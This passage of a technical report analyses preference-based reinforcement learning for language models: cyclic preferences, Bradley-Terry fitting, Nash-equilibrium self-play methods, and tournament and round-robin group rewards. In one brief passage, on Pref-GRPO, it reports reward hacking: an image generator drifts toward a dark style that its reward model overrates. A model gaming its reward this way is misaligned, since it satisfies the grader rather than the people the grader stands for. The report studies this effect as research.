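The objective doesn't assume that each response has a single score, so cyclic preferences cause no contradiction, and the optimal policy is unique. But that policy depends on μ, which serves as the pool of comparison responses. If μ and the reference policy both produce A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each, then with β = 0.01 the optimal policy produces C 97% of the time. B beats that policy in 66% of comparisons.

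### Fitting one score per response

Developers who fit a Bradley-Terry reward model instead of using live comparisons don't choose a reference, but the mix of training pairs has a similar effect. The usual method is maximum likelihood, which finds the scores that make the observed verdicts most probable. If response i met response j in n_ij comparisons and won w_ij of them, the log-likelihood is the sum of w_ij·ln σ(s_i − s_j) over all ordered pairs. Its slope with respect to s_i is

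Σ_j [w_ij − n_ij·σ(s_i − s_j)]

At the maximum, every slope is zero, so

Σ_j n_ij·σ(s_i − s_j) = Σ_j w_ij

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for response i, and the right side is the number it actually had. Once the number of comparisons for each pair is fixed, the scores depend only on each response's total wins. Information about which opponents the wins came from, which would reveal a cycle, has no effect on the scores.

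With 100 comparisons of each pair, A wins 67 times against B and 33 times against C, for a total of 100. B and C also win 100 times each. Equal scores predict the same totals, with 50 wins against each opponent. The log-likelihood is concave, so only equal scores maximize it. The fitted model therefore predicts a 50% win rate for every pair, though the true rates are all 67% or 33%.

Unequal numbers of comparisons can create an order:

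| Comparisons A–B, B–C, C–A | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100, 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 200, 100, 200 | 0 | −0.17 | +0.17 |
| 300, 100, 100 | +0.19 | −0.19 | 0 |

The second row uses the proportions produced by sampling pairs from a policy that writes A half the time and dropping pairs of identical responses. C ranks first, as it did against the pool with the same composition. In the third row, the extra comparisons between A and B rank A first. The model then predicts that A beats C 55% of the time, but the grader prefers A to C only 33% of the time.

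*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) points out that, in general, a fitted reward depends on the policy that generated the training pairs. A model that reads both responses and predicts the preference between them avoids this dependence in principle, because it learns each pair's probability separately.

Even balanced data rarely produce an exact tie. With 100 comparisons per pair, each response's total wins vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 7, so one response usually comes out slightly ahead. Swamy, Dann and colleagues point out in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) that a tiny difference in fitted reward can lead to an entirely different optimal policy. Without a drift penalty, the policy would produce only the response that happened to score highest.

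### A policy that no other policy beats

Game theory offers a target that depends on neither a reference nor a pool. Munos and colleagues look for the policy π that maximises its win rate against the strongest possible rival:

max over π of min over π′ of P(π beats π′)

Here P(π beats π′) is the average probability that a response from π beats one from π′. Choosing the two policies is a two-player game in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and a solution is a Nash equilibrium. The game is symmetric, so by von Neumann's minimax theorem, some policy wins at least half the time, on average, against any rival.

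In the example, that policy writes A, B and C each a third of the time, and any other policy wins exactly half of its comparisons against it. A policy that wrote only A would lose to C 67% of the time.

When the three preferences differ in strength, each response's equilibrium share is proportional to the margin between the other two, where the margin is the amount by which the winner's probability of winning exceeds one half. If the probability that A beats B rises from 2/3 to 5/6 while the other two probabilities stay at 2/3, the margin between A and B doubles, and the shares become 25% for A, 25% for B and 50% for C. The stronger preference for A over B raises C's share because B, which beats C, now loses to A more often. Against a pool with equal shares, A would instead have the highest expected win rate, at 0.56.

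Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium is less sensitive than the reward-maximising policy to small changes in the mix of people whose preferences are in the data. They describe a population of three equally common groups. One group prefers A to B, one prefers B to C, one prefers C to A, and each is indifferent about the other pairs. This gives the same cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. If the group that prefers A to B shrinks by 3 percentage points and the others grow equally, a Bradley-Terry reward model gives B the highest reward, and the policy that maximises this reward writes only B. If that group grows by 3 points instead, the policy writes only A. The equilibrium hardly changes. In the first case, it moves from one third each to about 35% A, 35% B and 30% C.

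Zeng and colleagues also argue that to keep the Bradley-Terry model valid in such a population, a developer would have to use one person's preferences and discard the rest, whereas an equilibrium method can learn from all of them.

When one response beats every other, the equilibrium policy always writes that response. Suppose a fourth response, D, beats each of A, B and C 55% of the time. Training against A would still favour C, which beats A 67% of the time, but the equilibrium policy would always write D. Swamy and colleagues note that if a reward function explains all the preferences, the equilibrium is the policy that maximises that reward.

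### The drift penalty and the equilibrium

Adding the usual KL penalty for both players changes the target. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that the penalised game has a single equilibrium, known in economics as a quantal response equilibrium. It satisfies

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(P(y beats π*)/β)

This is the formula for the optimal policy against a fixed pool, with the policy itself replacing the pool. The table compares the two cases, using a reference policy that produces A half the time and a fixed pool with the same mix of responses.

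| β | Comparison distribution | A | B | C | Win rate of the best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Fixed pool | 48% | 16% | 36% | 55% |
| 0.1 | The policy itself | 42% | 23% | 35% | 53% |
| 0.01 | Fixed pool | 3% | 0% | 97% | 66% |
| 0.01 | The policy itself | 33% | 32% | 35% | 50.3% |

A strong penalty keeps both policies near the reference policy, so the two targets are similar. As the penalty weakens, the policy trained on the fixed pool becomes easier to beat and the equilibrium policy becomes harder to beat.

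### Reaching the equilibrium

A method also has to find this policy, which the rotating self-play update fails to do. Swamy and colleagues prove that the average of the policies over a whole run can still converge. Their method, SPO, computes rewards by comparing outputs of the current policy in a round robin. They also show that one player competing with itself is enough, instead of the usual two players trained against each other, because the game is symmetric.

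The guarantee requires a learning rule whose average reward per round falls short of the best single policy's by an amount that shrinks toward zero. In the example, a policy that favours A, then C, then B can give each response an equal share when averaged over all rounds. The policy from the last round might favour A heavily, and C would then beat it.

Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on simulated control tasks. When they combined the conflicting preferences of different groups into a cycle, SPO consistently found a mixture of behaviours, while training with a reward model always settled on one. With noisy but transitive preferences, the two methods did about equally well.

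To use the average policy of a language model, a developer would have to store many checkpoints and pick one at random for each answer, or train another model to imitate the mixture. This is why researchers are interested in last-iterate convergence, where the final policy itself approaches the equilibrium.

The KL penalty can also stop the spiral from widening. If the reference policy produces the three responses equally often and the step size is unchanged, the rotating update spirals inward with β at 0.01 but still spirals outward with β at 0.004. Munos and colleagues use the penalty in Nash-MD, which compares the current policy with a blend of itself and the initial policy, and prove that the final policy converges to the equilibrium of the penalised game.

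Raheja and Pochhi mention another method, EGPO, which uses extragradient steps to reach last-iterate convergence. An extragradient step takes a trial step, calculates the update at the new point and applies it from the old one. In the example, an extragradient version of the rotating update shrinks the circle by about a quarter on each turn without any penalty.

In *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) aim for the equilibrium of the original game. They solve a penalised game, make its solution the new reference policy and repeat. They prove that the solutions approach the original equilibrium. In the three-response example with β at 0.1, each repetition removes a little over a quarter of the remaining distance once the policy gives the responses nearly equal probabilities. A weaker penalty removes more of the distance each time but makes each game harder to solve.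 Under their bound, a penalty ten times weaker can require about a hundred times as many updates.

They trained Gemma-2B on safety prompts for three rounds, replacing both the opponent and the reference policy with the current policy after each round. GPT-4o compared the results with the starting model:

| Model | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| After round 1 | 51.8% | 21.7% | 26.5% |
| After round 2 | 69.9% | 10.8% | 19.3% |
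| After round 3 | 79.5% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Without self-play, same number of prompts | 30.1% | 15.7% | 54.2% |

The paper attributes the poor result without self-play to overfitting to the opponent. The other figures suggest that the model simply changed less. More than half its comparisons were ties, and a separate model that scores harmfulness rated it about as safe as the self-play model was after one round. Either a fixed opponent that becomes easy to beat or a penalty that keeps pulling the policy back to its starting point would produce this result. The paper uses safety because it is a single, well-defined quality. There is therefore little reason to expect cyclic preferences, and the experiment can't show that the method handles them well.

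Win rates against one rival are also poor evidence that a policy is near an equilibrium. Zeng and colleagues report that a version of Nash-MD won 59.8% of comparisons with a conventionally trained model on text summarisation. In the three-response example, a policy that always writes A wins 67% of comparisons with one that always writes B, but loses easily to one that always writes C. The equilibrium policy wins only 50% against any rival. A more direct test would be to freeze the finished policy, train a new rival to beat it and measure how often the rival wins.

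Recent theory mostly extends the guarantee for the average policy. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues prove that this policy's distance from equilibrium falls in proportion to 1/√T over T rounds. Their method rewards average log-odds instead of win probability, which can shift the equilibrium slightly. For example, if A beats B with probability 5/6, C's share is 54% rather than 50%. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* proves the same rate when the preference model itself changes during training, as long as that model settles fast enough. Both proofs assume that the policy can represent the exact solution of each round and that training can find it. At this rate, reducing the distance tenfold takes a hundred times as many rounds, and the main experiments in both papers ran for three rounds.

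### Preference models that represent cycles

An equilibrium method can respond to a cycle only if the preference model represents it. A grader that reads both responses can do so, but it has to compare every pair to rank a group fully. The General Preference Model (GPM), the vector model of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, reads each response only once. In two dimensions, its log-odds that one response beats another are

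|v₁|·|v₂|·sin θ

where θ is the angle from the first vector to the second. Three vectors of length 0.89, spaced 120 degrees apart, reproduce the example exactly, since 0.89² × sin 120° is about 0.69, the log-odds of a 2/3 preference. With enough dimensions, the model can represent any set of pairwise log-odds. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which all the vectors end on a straight line that doesn't pass through the origin.

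The researchers built four sets of cyclic preferences from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates each response separately on qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. GPM predicted 100% of the preferences in every set, while a Bradley-Terry model predicted between 50.0% and 62.9%. No ranking of three responses can match more than two of the three preferences in a cycle, so the most a Bradley-Terry model could score was 67%. Three of its four results were close to that maximum, at about 62%, although the researchers describe its results as similar to random guessing. The test used new pairs from the training data, so it shows that GPM can represent cycles but is weaker evidence that it recognises them on new prompts.

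GPM also did better on RewardBench, a general test of preference models. Its best version raised the average score from 74.9% to 82.3% with Gemma-2B and from 90.6% to 91.9% with Llama-3.1-8B. Cycles can't explain this gain, because each RewardBench prompt comes with one better and one worse response, so a single score per response could fit every pair. The extra dimensions may make training easier or let the model use the prompt differently.

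Zhang, Zhang and colleagues then used both kinds of model to train Llama-3-8B. The table shows AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates after three rounds, with and without the adjustment for length. GPO is their training method, and the sizes listed are for the preference models.

| Training | Bradley-Terry, raw | GPM, raw | Bradley-Terry, adjusted | GPM, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO, 2B | 42.12 | 45.61 | 40.01 | 36.06 |
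| SPPO, 8B | 40.92 | 41.64 | 42.55 | 39.45 |
| GPO, 2B | 44.20 | 48.25 | 42.21 | 37.74 |
| GPO, 8B | 38.56 | 41.54 | 40.37 | 38.98 |

GPM led in all four raw comparisons but trailed in all four adjusted ones. Its policies' responses were 17% to 65% longer, so the raw gains probably reflect length more than quality.

### Separating the ranking from the cycle

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* shows that a two-dimensional GPM can't represent a cycle together with a response that beats everything in it. In two dimensions, one response beats another only if the other's vector lies less than 180 degrees away in a fixed direction of rotation. A dominant response would therefore need all the cycle's vectors to lie within the same half-circle, but they surround the origin. With four or more dimensions, the model can represent some such combinations, but for any fixed number of dimensions, there are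 cycles it can't represent together with a dominant response.

The paper's Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model (HRC) adds an ordinary score to the GPM term:

log-odds that y beats z = r(y) − r(z) + cyclic term(y, z)

A response with a high enough score can then beat everything in the cycle. One test used sets of four responses, three in a cycle and one that beats them all. Accuracy first rose to about 75%, which is what a model gets by learning the three pairs that include the dominant response and guessing the rest. It then rose towards 100% for the models that learned the cycle. HRC reached 75% faster than a four-dimensional GPM and ended with higher accuracy, while the two-dimensional GPM never learned the cycle.

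The division into a ranking and a cycle also depends on the composition of the response pool. It is unique only once one specifies a distribution of responses over which the cyclic term must average to zero. Each response's score is then its average log-odds against that distribution. In the three-response example, equal shares give every response a score of 0, so the preferences are entirely cyclic. With half A and a quarter each of B and C, the same preferences give scores of 0, −0.17 and +0.17, and C seems to have a real advantage.

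The theorem averages uniformly over the space of vectors, and HRC relies on the vectors having a mean of zero. The paper reports that the mean of a trained model's vectors was about (0.13, −0.51), so the model's cyclic term may contain part of the ranking.

On RewardBench 2, HRC averaged 57.6% with Gemma-2B, compared with 56.4% for the best GPM and 55.9% for Bradley-Terry. With Llama-3.1-8B it scored 71.0%, 0.85 points above Bradley-Terry. These gains are about as large as the effects of minor design changes. Removing one of HRC's constraints lowered the average by 0.97 points in one version and raised it by 0.58 in another.

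In round t of policy training, the paper multiplies the ranking term by 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic term by 1 − 1/√t, so training emphasises the ranking at first and brings in the cycle gradually. With Gemma-2B as the preference model, the trained policy won 46.8% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, compared with 42.1% for SPPO with GPM and 40.9% for SPPO with Bradley-Terry. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 44.75%, 1.75 points higher than with HRC and no schedule.

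If t counts the three training rounds, the cyclic term had weights of 0, 0.29 and 0.42, while the ranking term had 2, 1.71 and 1.58. The schedule's benefit could therefore come from amplifying the ranking term. Training with the same ranking weights and no cyclic term would test this.

### Mixtures, grader errors and cost

One objection to equilibrium training is that a user wants a good response, not a random draw from three. Swamy and colleagues reply that a mixture avoids leaving the same people dissatisfied every time. In their example, half the population prefers each of two options, and a slight error in the reward model leads the policy to choose one option almost exclusively. Alternating between the options spreads the dissatisfaction but does not satisfy more people on average. The equilibrium does not require alternating either, because with an exact tie every policy wins half the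 time, including one that always writes the same option. Only the drift penalty selects a particular mixture, the one the reference policy already writes.

A language model can already represent a mixture because it samples its responses. But developers often make sampling less random at deployment, which would bring back an arbitrary choice among A, B and C.

A more serious objection is that an equilibrium preserves the grader's errors. Suppose A is actually the best response and C the worst, but the grader prefers C to A only because C is longer. The equilibrium policy produces C a third of the time. Training against A would produce C, while training against B would produce A, but only because the error doesn't affect comparisons with B.

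The equilibrium does limit the effect of the grader's error. If the error becomes so strong that C always beats A, the shares move to 20% for A, 60% for B and 20% for C, so the policy writes both C and A less often than before. The convergence theorems take the grader's probabilities as given, so they don't guarantee that people would judge the responses to be good. When a known bias causes the cycle, correcting the grader is a better remedy than finding the equilibrium of its biased preferences.

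Equilibrium methods also make training harder and can use more memory. Zeng and colleagues say the main drawback of Nash learning is its harder optimisation problem, which requires cautious updates. Self-play removes the need to train a second player, but Magnetic Preference Optimization still keeps one extra model in memory. When the grader's preferences contain no cycle, the unpenalised equilibrium is to write the best available response. Under the Bradley-Terry model, unpenalised training against any reference has the same target. Strict cycles are rare in most measurements of newer graders, so the added difficulty and memory use may bring little benefit on many prompts.

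## Comparing each response with many others

When a trainer compares every response in a group with every other, no single reference decides the rewards. In the first example, the four responses had scores 1 point apart. Under the Bradley-Terry model, their average win probabilities against one another are 0.15, 0.37, 0.63 and 0.85, which GRPO turns into advantages of −1.33, −0.48, +0.48 and +1.33. Log-odds rewards gave advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, whichever reference was used. Average win probabilities give almost the same spacing because the responses used for comparison cover the same range of quality as the responses being scored.

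More partners also reduce the noise from using a single random reference, as *Writing-Zero* does. Suppose the scores of a policy's responses have a standard deviation of 1, and an average response's reward is its mean win probability against random samples from that policy. The standard deviation of that reward across draws is 0.21 with one partner, 0.08 with seven, and 0.05 with fifteen.

The reward still depends on the rest of the group. The response with a score of 2 wins 85% of its comparisons in the group above, but only 30% in a group whose other members score 1, 4 and 5. Training encourages it in the first group and discourages it in the second. GRPO with a scalar reward would have much the same effect, because it subtracts the group mean. But there the group changes only the baseline, while in a round robin it also changes the gaps between rewards. The rewards for the responses with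 scores of 1 and 2 differ by 0.23 in the weaker group and 0.19 in the stronger one.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, which of two responses has the higher expected reward doesn't depend on the other responses in the group. If preferences are cyclic, it can depend on them, just as it can depend on which responses make up a fixed reference pool.

### Five ways to rank eight attempts

Zhang and colleagues tested how many comparisons are needed for a group of attempts at the same request. They trained a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B model to plan trips with tools such as map search and train timetables, with eight attempts in each group. In each comparison, the grader, Qwen3-Max, read the reasoning, tool calls and final answers of two attempts and scored each one.

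The round robin ranks attempts by their share of wins. The anchor scheme compares seven sampled attempts with the policy's greedy output and ranks all eight by score. The greedy output is ranked by its average score. Seeded elimination uses that ranking to set up a knockout bracket that pairs the strongest attempt with the weakest, then ranks attempts by how far they get. Double elimination starts from a random draw and drops an attempt after two losses. The Swiss system runs about three rounds, pairing attempts that have the same record.

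All five schemes then convert the final ranking into evenly spaced rewards, so even equally good attempts produce a full-strength update, as with the in-group variant in *RRC*.

The table shows how often each trained model's plans beat a set of baseline plans. Each pair is graded in both orders but counted as one comparison. One of the five tasks, Search, is to find places near a given location.

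| Scheme | Comparisons for eight | All five tasks | Search | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 16.4% | 29.7% | 13.1% |
| Greedy anchor | 7 | 27.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Swiss system | 12 | 28.3% | 43.0% | 24.6% |
| Double elimination | 14 | 30.2% | 52.4% | 24.6% |
| Seeded elimination | 14 | 32.5% | 69.9% | 23.2% |
| Round robin | 28 | 32.9% | 66.3% | 24.5% |

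Nearly all the variation between schemes comes from Search. On the other four tasks combined, the greedy anchor did as well as the round robin while using a quarter of the comparisons. The 25-point gap on Search is too large to be explained by sampling error from its 50 test requests alone, but the table appears to report one training run per scheme, and another run might have produced a different gap.

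Zhang and colleagues say that seeded elimination estimates advantages almost as accurately as the round robin. They base this on the similar win rates of the two trained models, 32.5% and 32.9%, rather than on how often the two schemes rank the same attempts alike. The schemes could rank attempts differently and still produce equally good models.

Seeding does help, because a random bracket can rank a strong attempt too low. In a random knockout of eight, the second-best attempt has a one-in-seven chance of meeting the best in the first round, in which case it ranks no higher than fifth even if the grader makes no errors. With correct seeds and an error-free grader, the published procedure ranks eight attempts perfectly. With sixteen attempts under the same conditions, its bracket pairs the first seed with the third and the second with the fourth in the second round, so the fifth- and sixth-best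 attempts finish above the third- and fourth-best. This reverses only 4 of the 120 pairs, and a conventional bracket would avoid it.

Zhang and colleagues compare the other schemes with the round robin, which they call an upper bound. It is an upper bound only on how faithfully a scheme can reproduce one grader's judgments. If Qwen3-Max tends to pick longer plans, the round robin will accurately reproduce that tendency. Seeded elimination also beat the supposed upper bound on two of the five tasks. Qwen3-Max was also one of the two judges in the final evaluation, so the win rates aren't fully independent of the training grader, although the judges' verdicts agreed with people's 73.9% of the time.

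### How finely one anchor can separate two samples

Zhang and colleagues argue that an anchor shows how far each sample is above or below it but misses subtle differences between two samples. This is wrong under the Bradley-Terry model with exact win probabilities, since any anchor puts the two samples in the right order. But it is a fair description when each comparison gives only a win or a loss, because noise can hide subtle differences.

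Suppose X is better than Y, and they beat the anchor with probabilities p_X and p_Y. If the trainer breaks ties at random, the chance of ranking X above Y after one verdict each is

1/2 + (p_X − p_Y)/2

If X is 1 point better than Y, comparing each with an anchor midway between them gets their order right 62% of the time. With the anchor 3 points below Y, this falls to 51%. A single direct comparison of X and Y gets the order right 73% of the time. Even the best-placed anchor is only as accurate as a direct comparison of two responses half as far apart.

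A round robin does better still because X and Y also face the same other opponents. In a group of eight whose other six members lie midway between X and Y, the 28 comparisons give X more wins than Y about 84% of the time, counting ties as half. Comparing each response with the midway anchor four times, with independent votes, takes 32 comparisons and gives only 75%. Each round-robin comparison provides information about two responses the trainer needs to score, whereas an anchor comparison provides information about only one.

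However, the anchor scheme in the experiment ranks attempts by the scores they receive beside the anchor, not just by verdicts, so it can separate two attempts that both beat the anchor. It separates them less finely when the scores are coarse or noisy. The anchor matched the round robin on four tasks, which suggests that this loss of resolution often matters little. In *RRC*, comparing responses within the group did about as well as comparing them with eight frozen anchors.

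In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, increasing the group size improved results more than any change of scheme. With seeded elimination, the average win rate rose from 20.8% for groups of two to 32.5% for groups of eight and 41.8% for groups of sixteen. A larger group gives each attempt more possible opponents, but it also gives the policy more chances to write an excellent plan, and Zhang and colleagues prefer the second explanation. Sampling sixteen attempts and ranking them in two separate groups of eight would help separate these effects.

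### Relative rewards without a pairwise grader

With groups of sixteen, the model trained by seeded elimination won 41.8% of comparisons, while the model trained by GRPO with single-response scores won 16.4%, no better than before training. The gap reflects three differences combined: seeded elimination used relative rewards, its grader compared attempts side by side, and that grader was also given the reasoning and tool calls, while the baseline's grader was given only the final answers.

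In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of relative rewards from that of side-by-side grading. They trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev with groups of eight images per prompt. In the baseline run, the grader UnifiedReward scored each image alone. In the main run, a related grader that reads two images at once compared every pair, and each image's reward was its share of wins. For the control, they converted UnifiedReward's single-image scores into win shares, counting the higher-scoring image as the winner of each pair.

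The table gives scores on UniGenBench, the paper's own test of how faithfully images follow prompts, and on GenEval, an older public test.

| Reward | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 61.30 | 62.92 |
| Single-image scores | 63.62 | 67.28 |
| Single-image scores converted into win shares | 64.32 | 68.13 |
| Win shares from the pairwise grader | 69.46 | 70.53 |

Most of the improvement came with the pairwise grader. The conversion accounts for only 0.70 of the 5.84 points gained on UniGenBench and 0.85 of the 3.25 gained on GenEval.

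Wang and colleagues nevertheless call the relative objective the key to stability. When raw scores were the reward, the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style that UnifiedReward scores highly, and converting the scores to relative rewards greatly reduced this drift. Wang and colleagues show this with sample images and do not measure how often the drift occurs, but the images are evidence about reward hacking, which the benchmark scores may not capture.

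Their explanation is that GRPO magnifies trivial differences between closely spaced single-image scores, while win shares spread from 0 to 1. The wider spread alone can't be the reason, because GRPO removes differences in spread. For example, scores of 0.80, 0.81, 0.82 and 0.83 become win shares of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, but both sets give exactly the same advantages, so any noise in the score differences remains.

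Converting raw scores to win shares reduces the effect of outliers. If the last image scores 0.90 instead of 0.83, its advantage is +1.70 with raw scores but stays at +1.34 with win shares. Training on win shares therefore reinforces an image with an unusually high score less strongly, whether it earned that score by being very dark or by being unusually good.

Comparing each image with seven others also made training fairly robust to random error. When Wang and colleagues flipped 10% of the pairwise verdicts, the UniGenBench score fell only from 69.46 to 67.92. A flip rate of 10% turns an expected win share of w into 0.1 + 0.8w, and GRPO cancels both the shift and the change of scale. The remaining random error averages out over seven comparisons, but a consistent bias in the grader would not.

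Grading time rose proportionally less than the number of comparisons because the grading server ran them in parallel. For groups of sixteen, grader calls per training step rose from 64 to 480, while grading time rose from 5 to 22 seconds.

### Repeated knockouts against exhaustive comparison

For long research reports, *Tournament-GRPO* replaces the round robin with repeated knockout tournaments. The trainer randomly places eight reports in a bracket, gives each report a point for every match it wins, and repeats the tournament several times with new draws. Each bracket takes seven comparisons, so four brackets take 28, the same number as one round robin.

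The exhaustive baseline uses the same policy (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) and the same grader (Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct), and rewards each report with its share of wins. The table below shows scores on Deep Research Bench. The training grader also scored the reports for the middle two columns. For the last column, a different model, from the Qwen3 family, scored the reports from the first epoch.

| Reward | Comparisons | After one epoch | After two epochs | One epoch, different judge |
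|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round robin | 28 | 46.25 | 50.57 | 35.32 |
| One knockout | 7 | 42.40 | 50.20 | 38.90 |
| Two knockouts | 14 | 51.01 | 52.96 | 41.45 |
| Three knockouts | 21 | 52.28 | 47.81 | 38.83 |
| Four knockouts | 28 | 46.33 | 55.04 | 42.71 |

*Tournament-GRPO* emphasises the best settings, which beat the round robin by 6.0 points after one epoch and 4.5 after two. But the best setting changed between epochs, and the one with three knockouts fell from first place to last. The results come from single training runs, and the paper compares ten tournament settings with only one exhaustive baseline. The ten settings averaged 47.1 after one epoch and 51.8 after two, only about 1 point above the round robin each time. The last column is better evidence for tournaments, since all four tournaments beat the round robin there. On a medical benchmark, however, only the version with two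 knockouts beat it, by 0.85 points.

It is surprising that fewer comparisons should do better at all, and the shape of the reward offers one explanation. In a round robin with an error-free grader, expected reward rises in equal steps from the worst response to the best. In a knockout, the best of eight always wins three matches, while the second best wins 1.43 on average and the third best wins one. Averaged over many draws, the advantages are:

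| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round robin | +1.53 | +1.09 | +0.65 | +0.22 | −0.22 | −0.65 | −1.09 | −1.53 |
| Repeated knockouts | +2.32 | +0.61 | +0.14 | −0.21 | −0.46 | −0.64 | −0.80 | −0.96 |

A knockout thus concentrates the signal on the best response and favours an ambitious style that sometimes succeeds very well, much as a strong reference does. Seeded elimination doesn't have this effect in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, because they convert the final ranks into equally spaced rewards.

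Position bias might also contribute. *Tournament-GRPO* shuffles the candidates before each round of a tournament but describes no shuffling for the baseline. If the baseline always showed the lower-numbered report first, and the grader picked the first of two equally good reports 60% of the time, report 1 would win 60% of such comparisons and report 8 only 40%. Showing each pair in random order in the round robin, or giving points for rank in both schemes, would test these explanations.

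### Removing contradictions before computing rewards

Comparing every pair of responses can reveal contradictions in the grader's verdicts, which some trainers repair before using the verdicts. *Taming the Judge* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measures the share of prompts whose verdicts contain at least one cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. On sets of four answers from RewardBench 2, this share averaged 4.9% across graders and reached 6.7%. It rises with group size, because a group of four responses contains only four sets of three, while a group of eight contains 56. If each set of three were as likely to be circular as in that test, a group of eight would contain about one three-response cycle on average.

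Their procedure treats the verdicts as a graph, with an arrow from each winner to each loser and no arrow for a tie. It then deletes the fewest arrows needed to remove every cycle. For groups of up to ten responses, a program can find these arrows by trying every possibility. Each response's reward is its remaining wins minus its remaining losses, and GRPO normalises these rewards as usual.

Suppose the grader prefers A to B, B to C, C to D, A to C and B to D, but also D to A. With the raw verdicts, A and B each have two wins and one loss, while C and D each have one win and two losses. Only one single deletion breaks every cycle, that of D's win over A. The rewards then become +2 for A, +1 for B, −1 for C and −2 for D. If D's win was an error, the procedure has recovered a ranking that the raw win counts obscured by tying A with B and C with D.

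Deleting a comparison to break a cycle is less useful when the cycle has only three responses. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each response has one win and one loss, so raw win counts give them equal rewards and no update, which is the right result if the three are equally good. Deleting C's win over A gives rewards of +1, 0 and −1 to A, B and C. Deleting A's win over B instead gives +1 to B, 0 to C and −1 to A. All three deletions are equally small, so an arbitrary tie-breaking rule decides which response training reinforces.

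If the trainer has win probabilities or several votes per pair, it can delete the least certain verdict in the cycle, much as *RRC* accepts the most lopsided verdicts first. Counting arrows alone does not use this information.

### Results with the contradictions removed

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with GRPO and Qwen3-8B with GSPO, a related algorithm that clips whole responses instead of single tokens. Qwen3-32B graded the training responses, and GPT-4.1 judged the trained models on Arena-Hard.

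| Reward | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 49.0 | 49.0 |
| Single-response scores | 48.5 | 50.0 |
| Ranking of the whole group in one call | 49.7 | 50.8 |
| Share of wins in a round robin | 51.4 | 51.8 |
| Elo ratings fitted to the verdicts | 51.8 | 51.1 |
| Wins minus losses after removing cycles | 52.7 | 52.3 |

Removing cycles raised the round robin's scores by 1.3 and 0.5 points. Each score is the highest reached at any point in two training runs, which favours methods whose scores fluctuate more and makes small gaps hard to interpret. On WritingBench, removing cycles raised the score slightly for the larger model and lowered it slightly for the smaller one.

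An ablation with another grading prompt casts doubt on what caused the gain. Raw win shares scored 51.2, and the full procedure, which deletes verdicts to break cycles, scored 52.7. Breaking cycles at random scored 51.6, and reversing verdicts instead of deleting them scored 51.0. Yet deletion and reversal produce almost the same rewards if they act on the same verdicts. In the example with four responses, the advantages are +1.26, +0.63, −0.63 and −1.26 after deletion, and +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 after reversal. For a cycle of three, the advantages are identical. With rewards this similar, the 1.7-point gap between deletion and reversal is hard to explain unless the reversal variant often picked different verdicts or scores vary a good deal between runs.

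The gain also did not clearly increase with the number of cycles. The procedure beat raw win shares by 0.6 points both with the grading prompt that produced the fewest cycles (on 2.3% of the RewardBench 2 sets) and with the one that produced the most (6.7%). It beat them with all four prompts in this test, and with three different graders, so some benefit is likely, but it may be smaller than the main results suggest.

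### When the cycle is real

If a cycle reflects stable preferences, the deleted verdict was correct. D may have beaten A because A contains a factual error that the comparisons with B and C did not reveal. Deleting that verdict would remove the only sign of the error and raise A's reward. The procedure always follows the majority of verdicts, which is sensible when errors are random and independent but not when a rare comparison reveals a real flaw.

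Removing cycles within each group also doesn't give training a consistent target. Suppose the grader always prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and a group contains two As, one B and one C. Deleting only B's win over C breaks both cycles (one through each A), so C is unbeaten and gets the highest reward. As training makes C more common, a later group may contain two Cs, one A and one B. The smallest deletion is then A's win over B, which leaves B unbeaten. Each group's rewards follow a ranking without cycles, but the ranking changes between groups, so the policy can keep cycling through A, B and C, as it does with raw win rates.

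Before deleting anything, a developer could repeat a sample of the contradictory comparisons with the responses in both orders. If the cycles recur in the same direction, the developer can read the responses and decide whether the cycles reflect a bias to correct or a preference worth keeping.

### Training a grader to score responses alone

Intergroup Relative Preference Modeling, the method in *IRPM*, instead uses comparisons to train a grader that scores one response at a time, so reinforcement learning needs no reference response. For each labelled pair, the training contrasts several of the grader's evaluations of the preferred response with several of its evaluations of the rejected one. In a simple version, suppose the grader scores the rejected response four times and gives it 5, 6, 7 and 9. A score of 8 for the preferred response is higher than three of those four scores, so the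 evaluation that gave it would earn a reward of 0.75.

The finished grader needs eight calls for a group of eight, compared with 28 for a round robin. A response's score no longer depends on the other responses in its group, though its GRPO advantage still does. Since every response gets a number, the scores from one round of grading can't form a cycle.

With this method, the scores still depend on comparison partners, but through the grader's training. When people's preferences are cyclic, the scores depend on which pairs they labelled, as in any reward model that gives each response a single number. The grader also has to distinguish between responses it never sees together. In the image experiment, most of the gain over single-image scores came from using a grader that saw both images, but Wang and colleagues didn't test a single-image grader trained in this way.
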